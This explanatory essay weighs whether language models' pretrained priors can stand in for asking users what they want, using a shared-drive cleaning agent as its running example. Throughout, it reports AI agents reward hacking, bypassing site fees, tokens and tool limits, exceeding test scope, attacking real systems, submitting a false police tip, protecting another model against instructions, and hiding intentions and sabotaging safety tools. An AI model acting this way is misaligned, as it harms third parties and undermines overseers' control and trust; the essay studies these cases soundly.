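Writing scenarios, questioning people and testing the agent all take time and money. Some researchers think language models make much of this work unnecessary. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of human text, so it forms expectations about what people want, called its *pretrained prior*, before anyone gives it a task. For example, pretraining gives a model cleaning up a shared drive grounds to predict that the user wants to keep signed contracts, even if nobody has demonstrated this.

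### The argument for skipping the procedure

The maze program of Kleine Buening and colleagues had no prior knowledge that people avoid lava, and it needed six demonstrations in three mazes to locate the goals. A person could tell a language model in one sentence, "any of the goals will do, but stay off the lava." In the earlier count of answers, a sensible prior cut the number needed from about 500 to 20. The environment-design procedure should therefore have to outperform a language model that has been given the request, since outperforming a learner with no prior knowledge proves little.

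Any method of inferring what people want needs some prior knowledge about them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't in general reveal both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. For example, a user who deletes a contract may have wanted it gone or may have clicked on the wrong file, and preferring the simpler explanation isn't enough to tell which.

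Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people act almost optimally. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a network to predict the reward behind new behaviour from examples of behaviour paired with rewards. They prove that with enough data no method can do better, provided that people behave the same way when the network is used as they did in the training examples. Pretraining might do something similar on a much larger scale, because human text is full of accounts of what people did and why.

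John Wentworth makes a general version of the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He reasons that any model that predicts people accurately must represent what they value in some form, and that the hard part is finding that representation so that training can use it. Networks trained only to predict often represent the concept "tree" very simply, for instance as the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule. He gives a 70 per cent chance that systems trained for prediction will represent human values simply too.

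Developers would then train the system further on human feedback. The feedback is only a rough guide to what people value, but the system could score well by using the model of human values it already has. This works only if the feedback is accurate enough to point to those values and too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of how people produced it. Wentworth warned that no feedback may meet both conditions and gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14 per cent, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10 per cent. He still thought this route might be more promising than inverse reinforcement learning, which at best approximates human values with a reward function.

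Later evidence supports the first of those steps. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity) on abstract descriptions of ten values. In six open models, the probes also detected those values in stories about concrete events and in the models' reasoning about decisions. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) mapped, for each of four models, which of 66 values the model represents in similar ways. The models' maps had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another.

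Garriga-Alonso makes a more confident case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, although he says he is not fully convinced. He argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. In one of his examples, a test by Apollo Research, a trading agent made an illegal trade after its managers put it under pressure. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0 per cent when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent was trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. But the example also supports having the agent ask what they want, because without a clear instruction it guessed that they wanted it to break the law.

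### Reward functions written from a description

A language model can also turn a description of a task into a reward function. Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, in *OCALM* (2024), gave a model short descriptions of four Atari games and the properties of the objects on the screen, but not the score. The model first wrote functions for relations between objects, such as whether a chicken had hit a car, and then combined them into a reward function. In Freeway and Seaquest, agents trained on this reward did about as well as agents trained on the real score. In Pong, they improved but did not reach that level.

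Without the prompts about relations, the model wrote a reward function for Freeway that failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent did not learn the game. These games are also easy cases for a prior, since each has one accepted aim, which the description largely reveals.

On harder tasks, an agent can succeed without doing what the instruction says. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. They first used Eureka, an earlier system that uses a language model to write several reward functions, trains a robot on each and revises the best one using numerical results. The robot learned to throw the package instead of pushing it.

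GPT-5, which wrote the reward functions, had read the words "maintain contact", so it did not lack information about the intent. But the numbers it received did not show how the package had reached the target. Lee and colleagues' own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), splits the instruction into subtasks and has GPT-5 analyse videos of the trained robot. GPT-5 scores each subtask, describes what went wrong and rewrites the reward function. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1.

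| System | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Following the instruction, tabletop | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Following the instruction, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the package task, the robot under RDA soon delivered the package every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso. Later revisions raised its score for following the instruction from 0.30 to 0.68. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have stopped too early.

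GPT-4.1 scored instruction-following and may share some of GPT-5's misjudgements, so part of RDA's advantage could come from agreement between the two models. The method also still takes 40 training runs for a humanoid task, with eight candidate reward functions in each of five rounds. That is fewer than the 280 in the maze and control experiments, but far more than guessing the reward from a single sentence would require.

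### Explaining a goal instead of demonstrating it

AI companies already rely on the prior from pretraining when they train a model's character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic explains that Claude uses this document to produce training data, including conversations, responses that fit the described values, and rankings of possible responses. A model could not do this unless it already understood most of the document's words for values.

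Training on documents is partly meant to address the same ambiguity that environment design tries to remove. Anthropic suggests that training on demonstrations can fail because the demonstrations fit more than one general rule. Its proposed remedy, *model spec midtraining*, adds a stage between pretraining and training on demonstrations, in which the model trains on varied generated documents that discuss what its specification says and why. In related work, Anthropic found that teaching a model to explain why some actions were better than others could work better than demonstrations alone. Fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably also helped, even on tests that looked nothing like the stories.

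For the shared drive, developers could explain to the agent that a duplicate is a file with identical contents, whatever its name. This might teach the agent as much as hundreds of practice drives with misleading file names. Developers would still need to test the agent on a file such as "Advertising copy", because an agent can understand an explanation and still learn a shortcut that earns more reward.

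*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of why explanations might work so well. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a few examples or a description might be enough to pick out a character the model already knows.

These methods convey what a developer wants from a model in general. A constitution can include an instruction to respect the user's wishes, but it can't specify what they are for this drive.

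### What most people want and what this user wants

A perfect model of what people want would still guess wrong about some of them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a share m of people prefer the more popular one. Two people chosen at random disagree with probability

D = 2m(1 − m), so m = ½(1 + √(1 − 2D)).

If the disagreement rates of 23 to 37 per cent that Freedman and colleagues report came entirely from different preferences, and every question split people in the same proportion, then m, the share who hold the majority preference, would lie between about 0.87 and 0.75. A model that knew exactly what most people want, but nothing about this user, would be wrong about the user's preference 13 to 25 per cent of the time. Reducing that error would require information about the user, which more training on text about people in general would not provide.

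An agent often has some clues about what its user wants. If a folder on the drive contains an email about next month's audit, a capable model can infer why the spare contracts matter. But the evidence is mixed on whether models can learn one person's preferences from a few clues. In the flight-booking task described earlier, a small model without special training did no better than chance at matching an ideal assistant. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, people improved the program's predictions by editing what it had inferred about them, so the program had missed things they knew about their own tastes.

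The default guess also depends on which model makes it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured "agency", which includes achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured "communion", which includes friendship and belonging. The difference remained when the human preference data and the training process were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the pretrained models. Liu and colleagues found that a different set of models agreed on which values resemble one another, but models can evidently agree on this and still disagree on which values matter most.

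This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace the user's answers with the prior. A company that switched its agent to another base model could get a different guess about the same drive, even though its users' wishes had not changed.

### Knowing a wish and acting on it

A correct guess about the user's wishes helps only if the agent acts on it. Garriga-Alonso concedes that models sometimes reward-hack and says they know it is wrong while they do it. He reports that such a model, when asked, admits that it is hacking and that hacking is bad, but he gives no figures for how often this happens. He finds this reassuring, since a model that admits to cheating is easier to catch. But it also means that a better account of what the user wanted would not have prevented the cheating.

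Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Instead of stopping at restrictions, it also worked around them to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for internal evaluations.

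A fee or a token is a clear sign that a website's owner doesn't want everyone to have the data. The case descriptions don't establish whether Claude recognised this and went ahead, or thought only about the task. An agent on a shared drive could make the same mistake if it found a locked folder and looked for another way in.

Stronger evidence of a gap between knowing and acting comes from Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that these signs made real harm more likely, but it attacked the systems anyway. It had been instructed to attack, though, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In some of the original incidents, the models tried to stop.

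Anthropic has also published case studies of simulated deployments in which agents acted against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. It reports substantial progress on its older blackmail tests, so training can reduce such behaviour.

Asking the user more questions would have prevented few of these failures. Companies do not need a discriminating scenario to learn that their users object to unauthorised access. If an agent knows this and still gains such access, developers need to test the agent's own goal, as described in the previous section, and limit what it can reach. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that a good prior is enough, but it does not show that identifying intents more precisely would solve the problem.

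### How later training changes the prior

Training can also alter values that nobody meant to change. Liu and colleagues trained four open models on one value at a time and then tested them in 11,188 scenarios, each of which set two values against each other. Let a be how strongly the original model favoured some other value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ how strongly the retrained model favoured it. The effect of the training is

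(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values did better, at 0.45, against a maximum of about 0.89 for this kind of prediction. So the side effects follow a pattern, but a developer can't infer it from how the values are described. Liu and colleagues also cite a study that found training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

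Training a cleaning agent to value tidiness might change how candidly it reports what it deleted, and developers could not foresee this from the descriptions of tidiness and candour. The same could happen after they had correctly identified the user's intent by asking, so this is an objection to relying on any goal after training without testing the agent again.

Reward hacking in training can have even wider effects. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. Garriga-Alonso points out that the training caused less misalignment when Anthropic told the model that hacking was acceptable. The model learned something different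 from the same rewards because it had been told something different about what the developers allowed. This fits the idea that language can resolve ambiguities in rewards.

Researchers disagree about how firmly pretraining fixes a model's values. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that pretraining produces a chaotic mixture of perspectives with no commitment to any of them, and that later training may come too late to create that commitment. It proposes designing the data to reflect chosen values from the start. Marks and colleagues also begin with a mixture of characters, but think later training can select a good one. Anthropic is less sure that this will last, because longer and more intensive training after pretraining might make models less like any character in human text. It also leaves open whether that training gives models goals of their own.

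### Where the prior is weakest

A prior learned from text is most useful in situations people have often written about. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an unusual one. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Almost anyone would know not to do this, but few people have ever been told to do something typical on a random page, and the instruction did not make an exception for cases like this one.

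In another case, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and affected real people and organisations. The test was deliberately demanding, so that rate is a poor guide to behaviour in office work. But the case does show that good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it has unusual powers.

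Optimists reply that developers can learn from such mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. Garriga-Alonso likewise expects that people can fail many times and still be fine. This is a good argument for relying on the prior when someone notices each mistake and can undo it. It does little to help a user who has lost the only copy of a contract, even if developers learn from the mistake.

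### Keeping identification for what remains

A sensible compromise is to use the prior to narrow the list of candidate intents, and explicit identification only for those that remain. Suppose the agent starts with the four usual intents for the drive plus the audit, all equally likely, so its uncertainty is 2.3 bits. After reading the request and looking at the files, it might assign 80 per cent probability to "remove only duplicates", 15 per cent to the audit and 5 per cent to the other three combined. Its uncertainty is then about 1 bit, and most of the remaining risk concerns the contract copies, so the agent should ask about those.

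The prior can also be too confident. Assume again that one answer in ten is wrong. If the prior gives the audit a probability of 15 per cent, one refusal to delete a contract copy makes the audit more likely than "remove only duplicates". If the prior gives it only 0.1 per cent, it takes four refusals. If the model's list omits the audit, no number of refusals can make the model infer it, so the list still needs a "none of these" option.

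Whether to run the procedure at all depends on how much it would save. Let p₀ be the chance that the prior's best guess is wrong and p₁ the chance of a wrong guess after the procedure. Let L be the loss from each mistake, n the number of times the agent uses the answer before someone would notice a mistake, and C the cost of the procedure. It is worth running if

n × (p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Irreversible actions make L large. Personal or contested preferences make p₀ large, because no single guess suits everyone. Using the same answer repeatedly makes n large.

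Compare two tasks. In the first, a user asks an agent to correct the spelling in a memo. The agent is fairly sure that the user doesn't want the sentences rewritten, and if it is wrong the user can reject the changes in a few minutes. In the second, an agent cleans up a team's shared drive every month, and nobody would notice a systematic mistake until the yearly audit. Plausible figures might look like this:

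| | Correcting a memo | Cleaning a drive every month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prior's guess is wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of a wrong guess after the procedure | 1% | 2% |
| Loss from each mistake | 4 minutes | 8 hours |
| Uses before anyone notices | 1 | 12 |
| Expected saving | 10 seconds | 17 hours |
| Time the user spends answering | 5 minutes (one question) | 100 minutes (20 questions) |

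For the memo, even one question wastes the user's time. For the drive, 20 questions are easily worth asking, but only because the agent uses the answers all year. Over a single clean-up, the answers would save an expected 86 minutes, less than the questions take. If one mistake could destroy something that takes 40 hours to replace, the expected saving would rise to about seven hours, but the agent could often avoid that loss more easily by making a backup.

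The weak point of this calculation is p₀, because a model that has overlooked an intent will also underestimate its chance of being wrong. Instead of taking the figure from the model, developers can let agents act on the prior in a random sample of reversible tasks, ask the users afterwards whether the result was what they wanted, and count the mistakes. They should count separately for each kind of task, since a model that is nearly always right about memos may often be wrong about drives.

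Developers also have to write and check the scenarios, and this can take far longer than users spend answering them. But developers can reuse a scenario even when users' answers differ. For example, one company wants its contract copies kept and another wants them deleted, but the same question about a folder of copies is useful at both. Developers could therefore build a small library of scenarios on which users often disagree and leave everything else to the prior.

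Identifying preferences is not enough when they conflict. For example, the finance department may want to keep every copy of the files on a team's drive, while the IT department wants to free up the space. The procedure can show which files the two departments disagree about, but someone at the company has to decide whose wishes the agent should follow.
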